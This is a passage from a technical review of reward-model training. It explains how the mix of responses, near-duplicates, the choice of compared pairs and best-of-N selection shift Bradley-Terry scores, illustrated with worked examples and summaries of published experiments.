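R therefore scores higher than B exactly when G makes up more than 20% of the pool, however R and B divide the rest. R wins all its comparisons with G, while B wins only 60% of them, so adding G to the pool helps R more. Solving the matching conditions numerically, with R and B equally common, gives the fitted gaps:

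| Share of G in the pool | Pool win rate of R | Pool win rate of B | Fitted gap of R over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.450 | 0.550 | −0.41 |
| 10% | 0.505 | 0.555 | −0.21 |
| 20% | 0.560 | 0.560 | 0.00 |
| 33.3% | 0.633 | 0.567 | +0.31 |
| 60% | 0.780 | 0.580 | +1.10 |

The judges and their opinions are the same in every row. Without G, the gap of −0.41 is the logarithm of the true odds, two to three, so the fit is exact. As G's share approaches 100%, the gap grows without limit, because no judge prefers G to R.

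With equal shares, the scores are 1.55 for R, 1.24 for B and 0 for G. They predict that R beats B with probability 0.58 (the true value is 0.40) and beats G with probability 0.82 (the true value is 1). The first prediction is 0.18 too high and the second is 0.18 too low, so R's predicted overall win rate is correct even though the first prediction has the wrong winner.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the example on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The prompt asked for a favourite colour. For each of 2,048 training comparisons, they drew two different colours and one of the five judges at random, and recorded which colour that judge preferred. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used its scores to train a second copy of Gemma by reinforcement learning.

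With all three colours in the data, the trained model answered red with probability close to 1. With only red and blue, it answered blue almost every time. Both results match the sign the table predicts for G's share. Training also magnified a small gap, turning a score difference that corresponds to a 58% preference for red into near-certainty. The researchers had set the penalty for moving away from the starting model to zero, so nothing kept the model from always choosing the top-scoring colour.

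The prompt for the two-colour run also did not mention green, so the experiment changed the prompt as well as the menu. The prompt probably does not explain the reversal, because the calculation predicts the reversal from the comparisons alone. The experiment confirms that a real network can behave as the theorem predicts, but it uses an artificial population and three one-word answers.

Another run used three judges whose majorities form a cycle, preferring R to B, B to G and G to R, each by two to one. When the three colours have equal shares of the pool, each has a win rate of one half, so their ideal scores are equal. But the trained model returned green with probability one. Random variation in the data or in training must have broken the tie. Unequal shares would also break it, since in this population R ranks above B when G's share is below a third and below B when G's share is above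 a third.

### Why some change of pool must move the scores

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves the general result behind the colour example. If the best-fitting scores for one pool give the wrong win probability for at least one pair, then some other pool, with the same responses in different proportions, has different best-fitting scores.

The proof makes one member of the misjudged pair more common. In the colour example, the scores fitted with equal shares overstate R's chance of beating B. If the shares of R and G fall by half, to one sixth each, and B's rises to two thirds, R's true win rate against the pool is 0.52. The old scores predict 0.60, because R's pairing with B now carries more weight and the errors no longer cancel. The old scores therefore violate the matching condition and cannot be the best fit for the new pool. Refitting changes R's score minus B's from +0.31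 to −0.07.

The theorem as printed states that the gap between the two misjudged responses must change. The proof shows only that the gap between one of them and some response in the pool must change, which is slightly weaker but still enough to prove that the scores depend on the pool.

Sometimes a very small change reverses an order. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally common types of user who follow the Bradley-Terry model but disagree about three responses:

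| Type of user | Score of response 1 | Score of response 2 | Score of response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |

When responses 1 and 2 are equally common, raising the share of response 3 from 2% to 4% moves response 1 from below response 2 to above it. The order reverses at about 3.7%. Such a small share is enough because users as a whole are almost evenly split between responses 1 and 2, with 49.8% preferring response 1. Response 1 beats response 3 57% of the time, compared with 52% for response 2, so a few comparisons with response 3 outweigh the narrow majority for response 2.

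### How often the order changes in practice

The theorems show that the score can depend on the pool under misspecification. They do not establish how large the effect is for a realistic change of pool, or how often it reverses the order of two responses in real preference data. The constructed examples cannot be used to estimate either quantity, because their preferences were chosen to produce a reversal.

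There is good evidence of hidden context in real data. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied HH-RLHF, a dataset in which judges chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. They trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. They used these distributions to calculate how much of the variation in scores the text explained, and attributed the rest to hidden context. In one version of the method, the text explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the combined data.

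They also trained ordinary reward models on the same data and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, the model trained on harmlessness for 3.7%, and the model trained on both for 25.1%. Mixing the two criteria gave a rate between the other two, as the theory predicts. But this experiment varied the criterion and not the pool, so it does not measure how much the scores would change if the judges compared the same responses with something else.

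Shirali and colleagues come closer to a measurement, using 1,519 multiple-choice questions from 19 Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They treated the answer options as the responses, sorted the participants into types by political leaning, and estimated each type's scores from how often its members chose each option. From these scores they calculated the pool win rates, first with all options equally common and then with the options in other proportions.

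For 306 questions (20%), changing the shares could change the ranking of the options, and for 136 (9%), it could change which option came first. In half of the cases, moving less than 23% of the pool from some options to others was enough.

In one of these questions, 5,101 people rated how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". When each option made up an equal share of the pool, the third had the highest pool win rate, although it was the second or third choice of each political group. Moving 20% of the pool between options was enough to give a different option the highest win rate.

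These figures count the questions for which a reversal is possible. For each question, Shirali and colleagues searched for the smallest change of pool that would alter the ranking. A developer's actual change might go in a direction that doesn't alter it, so a random change would reverse fewer than 20% of the rankings. But the researchers also assumed that everyone with the same political leaning shares one set of scores, and disagreements within each group could make further reversals possible.

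The survey results also may not generalize to chatbot responses. Participants chose from a full list of a few fixed options, so the pairwise preferences in this study are estimated rather than observed. Political questions may also divide people more than most chatbot requests do. A similar count would be harder to make for reward-model data, because a typical response appears in only one comparison. Researchers would have to estimate its win rate against the pool with a model, or pay judges to compare it with many more responses.

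## Near-duplicates and unbalanced pairing

Developers rarely choose the share of each kind of answer in the response pool. They sample responses from a language model, discard some and send pairs of the rest to judges, and these steps determine the shares. When judges disagree, two ordinary features of this process can change the scores. The pool may contain many versions of the same answer, and some responses may be paired with stronger responses than others are.

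### Many versions of one answer

Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few kinds of answer, with variants that differ mainly in wording, order or length. A developer can often find and merge exact copies, but near-copies are harder to remove. The number of near-copies depends on the sampling and filtering as much as on anyone's preferences.

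In the example with five judges and three colours, red scores higher than blue only if green makes up more than 20% of the pool. Suppose the pool contains four shades of red, four shades of blue and one green, and the judges treat all shades of a colour alike. The developer then samples three more shades of green:

| Pool | Share of green | Pool win rate of red | Pool win rate of blue | Fitted gap of red over blue |
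|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 red, 4 blue, 1 green | 11.1% | 0.511 | 0.556 | −0.19 |
| 4 red, 4 blue, 4 green | 33.3% | 0.633 | 0.567 | +0.31 |

The new shades of green reverse the order of red and blue, although they provide no information about either. Each helps red more than blue, so one would have produced a tie and two would have put red ahead.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that copying a response many times and sampling uniformly is equivalent to sampling the original more often. Near-duplicates can therefore change the pool by accident, and the results on pool win rates apply to them directly.

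### Robustness to clones

Voting theorists have long studied a similar problem. In 1987 Tideman proposed that a voting rule should be independent of clones, which are candidates so alike that no voter ranks anyone else between them. Under such a rule, adding a clone of one candidate does not change whether an unrelated candidate wins.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapted this idea to reward models. They represent each response as a point in space, for example by using an embedding, a list of numbers computed from a text so that similar texts usually get similar numbers. Let $r$ be the scores learned for a set of responses $M$, and $r'$ the scores learned after adding a new response $y'$. A training method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for every set $M$ and every tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that whenever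 $y'$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of some $y$ in $M$,

$$|r'(y) - r'(y')| \le \delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad |r'(z) - r(z)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every } z \in M.$$

The first condition requires the original and its near-copy to receive almost the same score, and the second requires all the existing scores to barely change. Both apply only when the observed win rates match the true ones, because in a small dataset the extra comparisons would add information, so the scores should change. The definition can refer to scores instead of the gaps between them because Procaccia and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which fixes the prompt offset.

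Standard Bradley-Terry training fails this test. The proof uses three types of judge, making up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, who each follow the Bradley-Terry model but rank three responses in different orders. Together they prefer the first response to the second with probability 0.64, the second to the third with probability 0.64, and the third to the first with probability 0.55. Adding an exact copy of the third response changes the pool win rates as follows:

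| Response | Win rate without the copy | Win rate with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Third | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Because scores follow pool win rates, the second response replaces the first as the top scorer. At least one of their scores must then have moved by some fixed amount. No choice of $\varepsilon$ can prevent this, because the copy is at distance zero from the original.

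### The "Describe Paris" experiment

Procaccia and colleagues tested the effect on generated text. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. The same model then played the judges, with instructions to act as one of three types of visitor:

| Share of judges | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
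| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

One dataset covered food, art and romance. The other added "restaurants", which raised the share of food-related descriptions from a third to a half, while the judges' tastes stayed the same. Each dataset contained 1,000 comparisons. The researchers trained small neural networks on embeddings of the descriptions and averaged the results over 20 runs.

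Romance had the highest average score with three topics, but art had the highest once "restaurants" was added. The judges' instructions explain the change. If the judges always followed their tastes, 60% would prefer food to romance and 70% would prefer art to food, so extra descriptions of food would make romance lose more often and art win more often. Each response was compared only once, as is common in real reward data, so the effect does not require repeated comparisons of identical texts.

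Procaccia and colleagues present the experiment as one case in which clones cause trouble, without concluding how common such cases are. They expect that answers to a plain request to describe Paris would fall less sharply into categories, and they note that the effect depends on the judges' preferences. The preferences of the three types of visitor form a majority cycle, which makes a reversal easy to produce. The study shows that clones can change which topic scores highest after training on generated text, but real judges may disagree less than these visitors do.

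A developer can also add duplicates on purpose. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) simulates this on leaderboards that rank language models by pairwise votes. For some models on some leaderboards, entering one clone moved the better-placed copy up about eight places on average. Part of this gain may be luck, since a developer with two entries can count the better result.

### Weighting by the share of the space

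Procaccia and colleagues' repair gives less weight to responses in crowded regions. Let $S$ be the space of all possible responses. The weight of a response is the share of $S$ that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the dataset:

$$w(y) = \frac{1}{|S|}\int_S \frac{\mathbf{1}[\,y \text{ is a nearest response to } s\,]}{\text{number of nearest responses to } s}\,ds.$$

The denominator splits any ties equally, and the weights sum to one. Training then minimises

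$$-\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large scores. If all the weights are equal, this is the standard method.

For example, suppose $S$ is a unit square with responses at three of its corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.250 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last response at (0.9,1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.340 and 0.240. The last response and its copy have a combined weight of 0.420, only slightly more than the 0.375 that the response had alone.

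Weighted training is robust to approximate clones if the difference between each judge's scores for two responses is at most a constant times the distance between them. The proof bounds the change in the learned scores by a multiple of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ that depends on the responses already in the dataset. Halpern and colleagues restate the definition of robustness with a single $\varepsilon$ for all datasets, which is a stronger requirement than the original proof establishes.

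In the Paris experiment, weighted training gave each topic roughly the same average score on both datasets, and romance stayed on top.

The weighted scores still depend on what each response is compared with. They rank responses by a weighted win rate, $\sum_z w(z)\,P(y \succ z)$, with the weights replacing the pool shares. Procaccia and colleagues show that the weighted loss approximates the loss on a dataset containing every response in $S$. The reference is therefore an even spread over the space instead of the responses the developer happened to sample. In the colour example, suppose the regions for red and blue are equally large. If green's region fills a third of the space, red leads blue by about 0.31, however many shades of green the pool contains. If green's region fills a tenth, blue leads red by about 0.21.

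Someone therefore has to choose $S$. For Paris, the researchers first used a cube in the embedding space. Much of that cube may correspond to no reasonable answer, so they also tried a smaller region around the observed descriptions. Romance came first with both choices, but different choices of $S$ won't necessarily agree in general.

Someone also has to choose a distance that reflects what judges care about. Two medical answers that differ by one digit in a dose may be close together in an embedding even though judges would value them very differently. The smoothness assumption would then fail badly. The theorem also assumes enough comparisons for every pair. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses into clusters that would each appear in many comparisons, but leave the effect of different groupings to future work.

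Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticise the weights because near-copies can receive very different ones. In the square, the copy gets 0.395 and the original 0.025, although they are 0.1 apart. If the two points moved together until they coincided, their weights would jump to equal shares. This does not contradict the guarantee, which concerns scores, not individual weights. With limited data, however, training would depend on the comparisons involving the copy and hardly at all on those involving the original.

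Berriaud and Wattenhofer construct other weights, originally for combining the tasks in a benchmark, that give similar items similar weights. They also show that a method that treats symmetric points equally and keeps the total weight of each cluster stable cannot have this property, because it must give some close neighbours very different weights. Their method takes the distance measure as given, as does a related method for social media posts in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026), so the developer must still decide which responses count as similar.

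### When responses meet different opponents

The results on pool win rates assume that all responses face the same mix of opponents. To drop this assumption, let $n(y,z)$ be the number of times judges compare $y$ with $z$. At the best fit, every response satisfies

$$\sum_z n(y,z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_z n(y,z)\,P(y \succ z).$$

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for $y$ against the opponents it met, and the right side is the number it won. *Prediction and Evaluation in College Hockey using the Bradley-Terry-Zermelo Model* (2020) gives the condition for sports teams, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* credits a 1979 paper by Fienberg with showing it. If both responses in each pair come independently from one pool, the condition reduces to the matching condition for pool win rates. Otherwise, a response with a higher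 win rate may have had easier opponents, and the scores need not follow the win rates. Gölz and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the link with the Borda count to this case.

A penalty on large scores also affects the balance of comparisons. The hockey paper shows that one common penalty is equivalent to giving every team a few fictitious games against an opponent with a score of zero, half won and half lost. The penalty therefore pulls the score of a response with few real comparisons towards zero.

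When the Bradley-Terry model holds, the balance condition corrects for the strength of the opponents. Suppose four responses, C, A, B and D, have strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, where the odds of one beating another are the ratio of their strengths. Judges compare A only with the strong response C, B only with the weak response D, and C with D. A wins one comparison in three and B wins two in three, but C beats D eight times in nine. Adding the log-odds from A to C, C to D and D to B puts A ahead of B by −0.69 + 2.08 − 0.69 = 0.69. This is correct, because A is twice as strong as B and the log of 2 is 0.69, so A would beat B two times in three.

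Now change a single preference, so that B beats A two times in three. All the other win probabilities stay the same. The following table shows how far A leads B under each set of preferences, if the judges compare the listed pairs equally often:

| Pairs compared | A's lead when A beats B 2/3 of the time | A's lead when B beats A 2/3 of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A–C, C–D, B–D | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| A–C, C–D, B–D, A–B | 0.69 | −0.42 |
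| A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| All six pairs | 0.69 | −0.07 |

The choice of pairs makes no difference with the original preferences, but with the changed preferences it determines which of A and B scores higher. In each of the last three rows, all four responses appear equally often, so only the pairing differs between these rows. A developer who balances how often each response appears can therefore still get different scores from different pairings.

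### How pairing becomes unbalanced

Strong competitors are often compared mainly with each other. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows users answers from two anonymous language models and fits a Bradley-Terry model to their votes. Gölz and colleagues report that the leaderboard adaptively samples new and highly ranked models more often. Reward data could show the same pattern if a developer paired each new model's responses mostly with one another and kept older comparisons between weaker responses. The gap between the two groups' scores would then depend largely on the few comparisons linking them. Gölz and colleagues also prove that some correlated pairings can make the resulting loss of average utility arbitrarily large.

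Another cause is adaptive sampling, which uses earlier results to choose informative pairs and so save human labour. Christiano and colleagues, for example, sent judges the clips on which their reward models disagreed most. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) tested several strategies in simulations aimed at the marking of school essays. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcome recovered the ranking best when judgements contained little or moderate noise. Such a strategy tends to pair essays of similar strength.

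Jayasinghe and colleagues also warn that adaptive selection can bias the estimates, because the observations are no longer independent. Suppose two responses are equally good, and a developer drops the first if it loses its first comparison but otherwise compares the pair once more. The first response's recorded win rate is 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and 100% a quarter of the time. The average is 37.5% rather than the true 50%, because an early loss ends the sampling before later wins can offset it. They also cite Bramley's warning that adaptive selection inflates the usual measure of a ranking's reliability.

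More data can remove this bias. Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that their estimates converge to the true scores if the procedure keeps choosing some pairs at random. But their proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds. If it does not, there are no true scores, and the estimates are a compromise that depends on which pairs the procedure favours.

Filtering can have the same effect. A developer might discard pairs on which the judges were closely divided, believing those verdicts are mostly noise. In the four-response example with the changed preferences, keeping only pairs with at least 75% agreement leaves A–D, B–C and C–D. B led A by 0.07 when all six pairs were equally common, but A leads by 0.69 after filtering, even though two thirds of the judges still prefer B in a direct comparison. The three remaining pairs form a chain, so the scores fit them perfectly, and no test of fit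 on the filtered data could reveal the conflict.

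## Best-of-N selection writes the pool into the score

Most of the effects described so far occur only when judges disagree. Best-of-N selection, a common way of building training pairs, can make score gaps depend on the response pool even when all judges rank responses the same way and make no mistakes.

### How developers build the pairs

A developer samples N responses to a prompt from the pool, and a judge picks the best one as the chosen response. The rejected response usually comes from the same N. In *best-vs-random* pairs, it is picked at random from the other N − 1 responses. In *best-vs-worst* pairs, it is the one the judge ranks lowest. With N = 2, both methods are just an ordinary comparison of two responses.

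The UltraFeedback dataset has about 64,000 prompts with four GPT-4-rated responses each. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) turned it into best-vs-random pairs by taking the top-rated response as chosen and one of the other three as rejected. Their own method pairs the best of N = 64 responses with the worst. They trained a preference model on half of a set of human comparisons, used it to run a tournament among 64 responses to each remaining prompt, and then trained a reward model on an equal mixture of human and tournament pairs. Accuracy on held-out human comparisons rose by up to about 2.3%, while doubling the amount of human data typically adds about 1%. The method can therefore help a reward model rank responses correctly, but accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher, not on the size of the gap.

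Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out which scores such pairs produce. They started from a simplified version, *best-vs-independent* pairs, in which the rejected response is drawn afresh from the pool and never shown to the judge. Unlike the practical versions, this one has an exact solution.

### From best-of-N to a percentile

As before, $\pi(y)$ is the share of response $y$ in the pool. Let $F(y)$, the percentile of $y$, be the probability that a random draw from the pool is no better than $y$, and let $F^-(y)$ be the probability that the draw is strictly worse. If no two different responses tie, $F(y) = F^-(y) + \pi(y)$.

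Response $y$ wins if none of the N draws is better than $y$ and at least one of them is $y$ itself. All N draws are no better than $y$ with probability $F(y)^N$. With probability $F^-(y)^N$ they are all strictly worse, so $y$ is not among them. The probability that $y$ becomes the chosen response is therefore

$$P_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N.$$

The rejected response is an independent draw from the pool, so the general log-ratio result from the earlier paper by Pukdee and colleagues applies. Up to the prompt offset, the learned score is

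$$r(y) = \log\frac{P_N(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

In a large pool where each single response is rare, $P_N(y)$ is approximately $N\,\pi(y)\,F(y)^{N-1}$. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the same expression for a continuous pool. The share $\pi(y)$ cancels, and $\log N$ is the same for every response, which leaves

$$r(y) = (N-1)\log F(y) + \text{constant}.$$

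In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) derived the correction for pools in which some responses are common. The ratio $P_N(y)/\pi(y)$ equals $F(y)^{N-1}$ times a factor between 1 and N, so a score gap differs from the value given by the percentile formula by at most $\log N$.

A better response has a higher percentile than a worse one in any pool that contains both, so it always gets the higher score. Pukdee and colleagues prove this without the large-pool approximation by writing the ratio as a sum of products of $F(y)$ and $F^-(y)$ with positive coefficients. Both quantities are larger for the better response, so best-of-N selection with an independent rejected response preserves the judges' order in every pool.

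### The same two responses in different pools

The gaps are not preserved. Suppose one response is at the 90th percentile of the pool and another is at the 50th. The gap between them is $(N-1)\log(0.9/0.5)$, or 0.588 times $N-1$. Now suppose the developer samples from a stronger language model, whose pool puts the same two responses at the 60th and 10th percentiles:

| N | Gap in the original pool | Gap in the stronger pool |
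|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 1.76 | 5.38 |
| 16 | 8.82 | 26.88 |

Every judge prefers the first response to the second in all six cases. Yet a score gap of 0.59 predicts that the first wins 64% of the time, and a gap of 5.38 predicts 99.5%. These percentages describe how often the first response is recorded as the winner, rather than how often judges prefer it. The second response may be the best in a weak group of N, and the fresh draw paired with it as the rejected response may be the first response. The better response is then recorded as rejected, although no judge has compared the two. In a large pool, this reversal occurs in one in every N + 1 pairs, because the fresh draw is as likely to be the best as any of the other N. The rate is therefore a third at N = 2 and a fifth at N = 4.

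Changing N multiplies every gap between scores by the same factor, so dividing the scores by $N-1$ would undo the change. Changing the pool can stretch some gaps and shrink others. Suppose a third response is at the 10th percentile of the original pool and the 5th percentile of the stronger one. At N = 2, the first response scores 0.59 above the second in the original pool, and the second scores 1.61 above the third. In the stronger pool, these gaps are 1.79 and 0.69, so no rescaling can turn one set of scores into the other.

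A developer changes the pool whenever they retrain the language model and sample new responses from it. Sessa and colleagues describe a method that repeatedly trains a model to imitate best-of-N selection from its own earlier version. If a model has learned to imitate best-of-4 selection perfectly, each response's percentile in the new pool is the fourth power of its old one, so two responses at 0.9 and 0.5 move to 0.66 and 0.06. This multiplies the logarithms of their percentiles, and therefore the gap between them, by four. A score learned from pairs built from the new pool with N = 4 would be 7.05 higher for the first response than for the second, up from 1.76.

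The percentile also discards how much better one response is than another. Sessa and colleagues note that the log percentile stays the same however the underlying quality scores change, as long as their order doesn't. A medical answer with a dangerous error could score nearly the same as a safe but clumsy one if the pool contained almost nothing between them in quality.

The logarithm gives more weight to differences among poor responses. At N = 2, the 40 percentage points from the 10th to the 50th percentile produce a gap of 1.61, while the 40 points from the 50th to the 90th produce only 0.59. This asymmetry disappears if the rejected response is the worst of a second, independent group of N. The score in a large pool is then

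$$r(y) = (N-1)\log\frac{F(y)}{1-F(y)} + \text{constant},$$

which treats the two ends of the pool alike. At N = 4, the responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles are now 6.59 apart instead of 1.76. The order is again correct, but the choice of rejected response has nearly quadrupled the gap.

### Error-free labels push the gaps up without limit

In the best-vs-random and best-vs-worst pairs that developers use, both responses come from the group the judge has seen. An error-free judge therefore always chooses the better response, whose recorded win probability is 1. Any finite gap between the two scores predicts a probability below 1, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, which is 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. If nothing limits the scores, there is no best fit, and so no formula for it.

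Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that a small dataset can also imply an infinite gap between two responses' scores when judges disagree. If 80% of judges prefer one response, three comparisons will all favour it about half the time, giving it an observed win rate of 100%. With one comparison per pair, as in most reward data, every observed win rate is 0% or 100%. They explain that a reward model's scores stay finite in practice because of underfitting and regularisation, which penalises extreme solutions.

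The size of a gap then depends on these limits and on how often the pair appears. Suppose a developer adds a penalty of 0.005 times the squared gap to the average loss, and two responses are compared only with each other, with the better one always winning. The best-fitting gap is 2.82 if that pair makes up half of the comparisons and 1.18 if it makes up 5%. The pool and N help determine how often the pair appears, so they affect the gap even though the judges always pick the same response.

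Different methods of restraining reward scores can assign different score gaps to the same comparisons. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, attribute poor generalisation to excessive spread in the magnitudes of the network's internal representations. They add a penalty that pushes the scores in each training batch to sum to zero, which restrains extreme values. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses a different penalty, which guarantees a finite best fit and slows the growth of a score gap as the predicted preference approaches certainty.

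Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in quality, because the estimated gap becomes unstable when one response almost always wins. Best-vs-worst selection instead picks the two responses in the group that are furthest apart.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the practical versions approach the independent ones as N grows, provided the reward model's scores are bounded. Best-vs-random and best-vs-independent data differ partly because of pairs in which the better response is labeled as rejected. These fall to about 6% of pairs at N = 16. The average squared difference between the two sets of fitted gaps is at most a constant divided by $N-1$. For best-vs-worst pairs, the corresponding bound shrinks exponentially, but the rate depends on how common the single best and worst responses are. If each is one in a million, as may happen with long texts, the bound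 hardly shrinks until N reaches the millions.

The bound for best-vs-random pairs is also loose. If scores can range from −5 to 5, two fitted gaps can differ by at most 20, so their squared difference cannot exceed 400. The constant in the proof is above a million. Fixed limits also conflict with the percentile formula when N is large. At N = 16, the formula puts a response at the 50th percentile 58.7 above one at the 1st, but scores in this range can differ by at most 10. In that case, the theorem implies that the two fits with limited scores will be similar, but not that either follows the formula.

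### Wider gaps and thinner coverage

The margins between the target scores and the connectivity of the comparisons (how well they tie the scores together) determine how quickly a reward model learns the correct order. A larger N widens the margins but reduces connectivity, because it concentrates the comparisons on fewer pairs.

Suppose a pool contains A, B and C in equal shares, and every judge ranks them in that order. After the developer discards pairs of identical responses, the comparisons divide as follows:

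| N | Rejected response | A–B | A–C | B–C | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The other one | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.00 |
| 4 | Random | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.6% | 2.20 |
| 4 | Worst | 17.9% | 64.1% | 17.9% | 1.62 |
| 16 | Random | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 1.51 |
| 16 | Worst | 0.15% | 99.7% | 0.15% | 0.01 |

If the rejected response is picked at random, a large N leaves almost no comparisons between B and C, but both are still often compared with A. If the rejected response is always the worst one, nearly all comparisons are between A and C, so the data contain almost no information about where B belongs.

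Pukdee and colleagues derive an accuracy bound for best-vs-independent pairs that combines the two effects. Its error term is proportional to $1/(N^2\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the connectivity. Increasing N reduces the error through $N^2$ but increases it by lowering $\lambda$. They describe connectivity as exponentially small in N, but their upper bound on it also includes a term that does not shrink as N grows. Connectivity can therefore level off, as it does at 1.5 in the example with random rejected responses.

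More comparisons reduce the error at any N, so wide margins matter most when data are scarce. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when preference labels are scarce. When labels are cheap, they recommend using a small N and putting the saved computation into more pairs.

### Experiments on the choice of N

Pukdee and colleagues first tested the trade-off on the same kind of synthetic data as in their earlier paper. They built best-vs-independent pairs from a uniform pool and averaged the accuracy over 20 runs. With few pairs, a larger N gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 matched or beat the larger values, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10% more accurate than N = 8. Pairs with an independently drawn worst response showed the same pattern.

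They then used prompts from UltraFeedback and sampled responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, acted as the judge and also labelled the test pairs. They trained the reward models as in their earlier tests on public datasets and repeated each run three times. A larger N again helped when there were few pairs, but as the amount of data grew, N = 2 caught up with the larger values without overtaking them. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity may matter less here because the test pairs do not cover the possible responses evenly.

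Best-vs-worst pairs gave higher accuracy than best-vs-random pairs in small datasets and about the same accuracy in large ones. The broad pattern also held with Gemma, Qwen and Ministral models, though results varied more when there were few pairs.

One comparison from the UltraFeedback experiment shows how much the recommendation depends on what counts as a label. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2:

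| Design | Training pairs | Responses to generate | Pairwise judgements in a knockout tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 16 | 2,048 | 32,768 | 30,720 |
| N = 2 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 8,192 |

The larger N needs a quarter as many training pairs but twice as many responses. Finding the best of 16 responses in a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons (the paper gives 4, which is the number of rounds). A judge who can only compare two responses at a time would therefore make almost four times as many comparisons in total. The larger N saves human effort only if picking the best of 16 takes less than four times as long as comparing two. That may be realistic for images, the example Pukdee and colleagues give, but it is harder with long texts.

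### Reshaping the pool

Pukdee and colleagues also propose changing the pool to widen the gaps that matter most for a task. They call the share of the pool that falls between two responses in quality the *between mass*, and argue that increasing it widens the gap. For safety, they recommend a pool with many mediocre but harmless responses, to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. For reasoning, they recommend many nearly correct solutions, and for general use, a pool spread across the middle and upper range of quality.

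To test this, they made responses in a chosen band of quality more or less common. The band covered 30 percentile points, such as the lowest 30% of responses to a prompt. The sampling procedure raised the band's share of the pool from 30% to about 68%, or lowered it to about 8%. From each reshaped pool they built 512 best-vs-random pairs with N = 4, trained a reward model, and averaged its accuracy over 10 runs:

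| Task and dataset | Changes that raised accuracy | Changes that lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | More low-scoring responses | More high-scoring responses; fewer low-scoring responses |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | Fewer medium-scoring responses | More high-scoring responses |
| General (UltraFeedback) | Fewer medium- to high-scoring responses | More medium- to high-scoring responses |

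GSM8K consists of school maths problems, so the researchers had to construct its test pairs. They paired a random correct solution with the incorrect one that Skywork scored highest. Because Skywork often scored incorrect solutions above correct ones, they kept only pairs in which the correct solution led by at least 2 points. The test therefore excludes cases in which Skywork preferred the incorrect solution. Solutions in the original pool mostly scored around 25, close to the average for correct solutions in the test, while the test's incorrect solutions averaged around 15. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that adding more high-scoring solutions moved the pool away from the range of scores that mattered.

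They interpret all three results as support for increasing the between mass. The percentile formula suggests a different explanation, at least for safety. If $m$ is the between mass and $y'$ is the worse response, the gap is

$$(N-1)\log\left(1 + \frac{m}{F(y')}\right).$$

A larger $m$ widens the gap only if $m$ grows by a larger proportion than $F(y')$, the share of the pool below the worse response. Making the lowest 30% of responses more common also raises $F(y')$ for many pairs. For example, two responses at the 10th and 50th percentiles would move to the 23rd and 77th. The share of the pool between them would rise from 40% to 55%, but at N = 4 the gap would fall from 4.83 to 3.67. Under the formula, this change cannot widen the gap between any two responses, yet it raised accuracy on the safety data.

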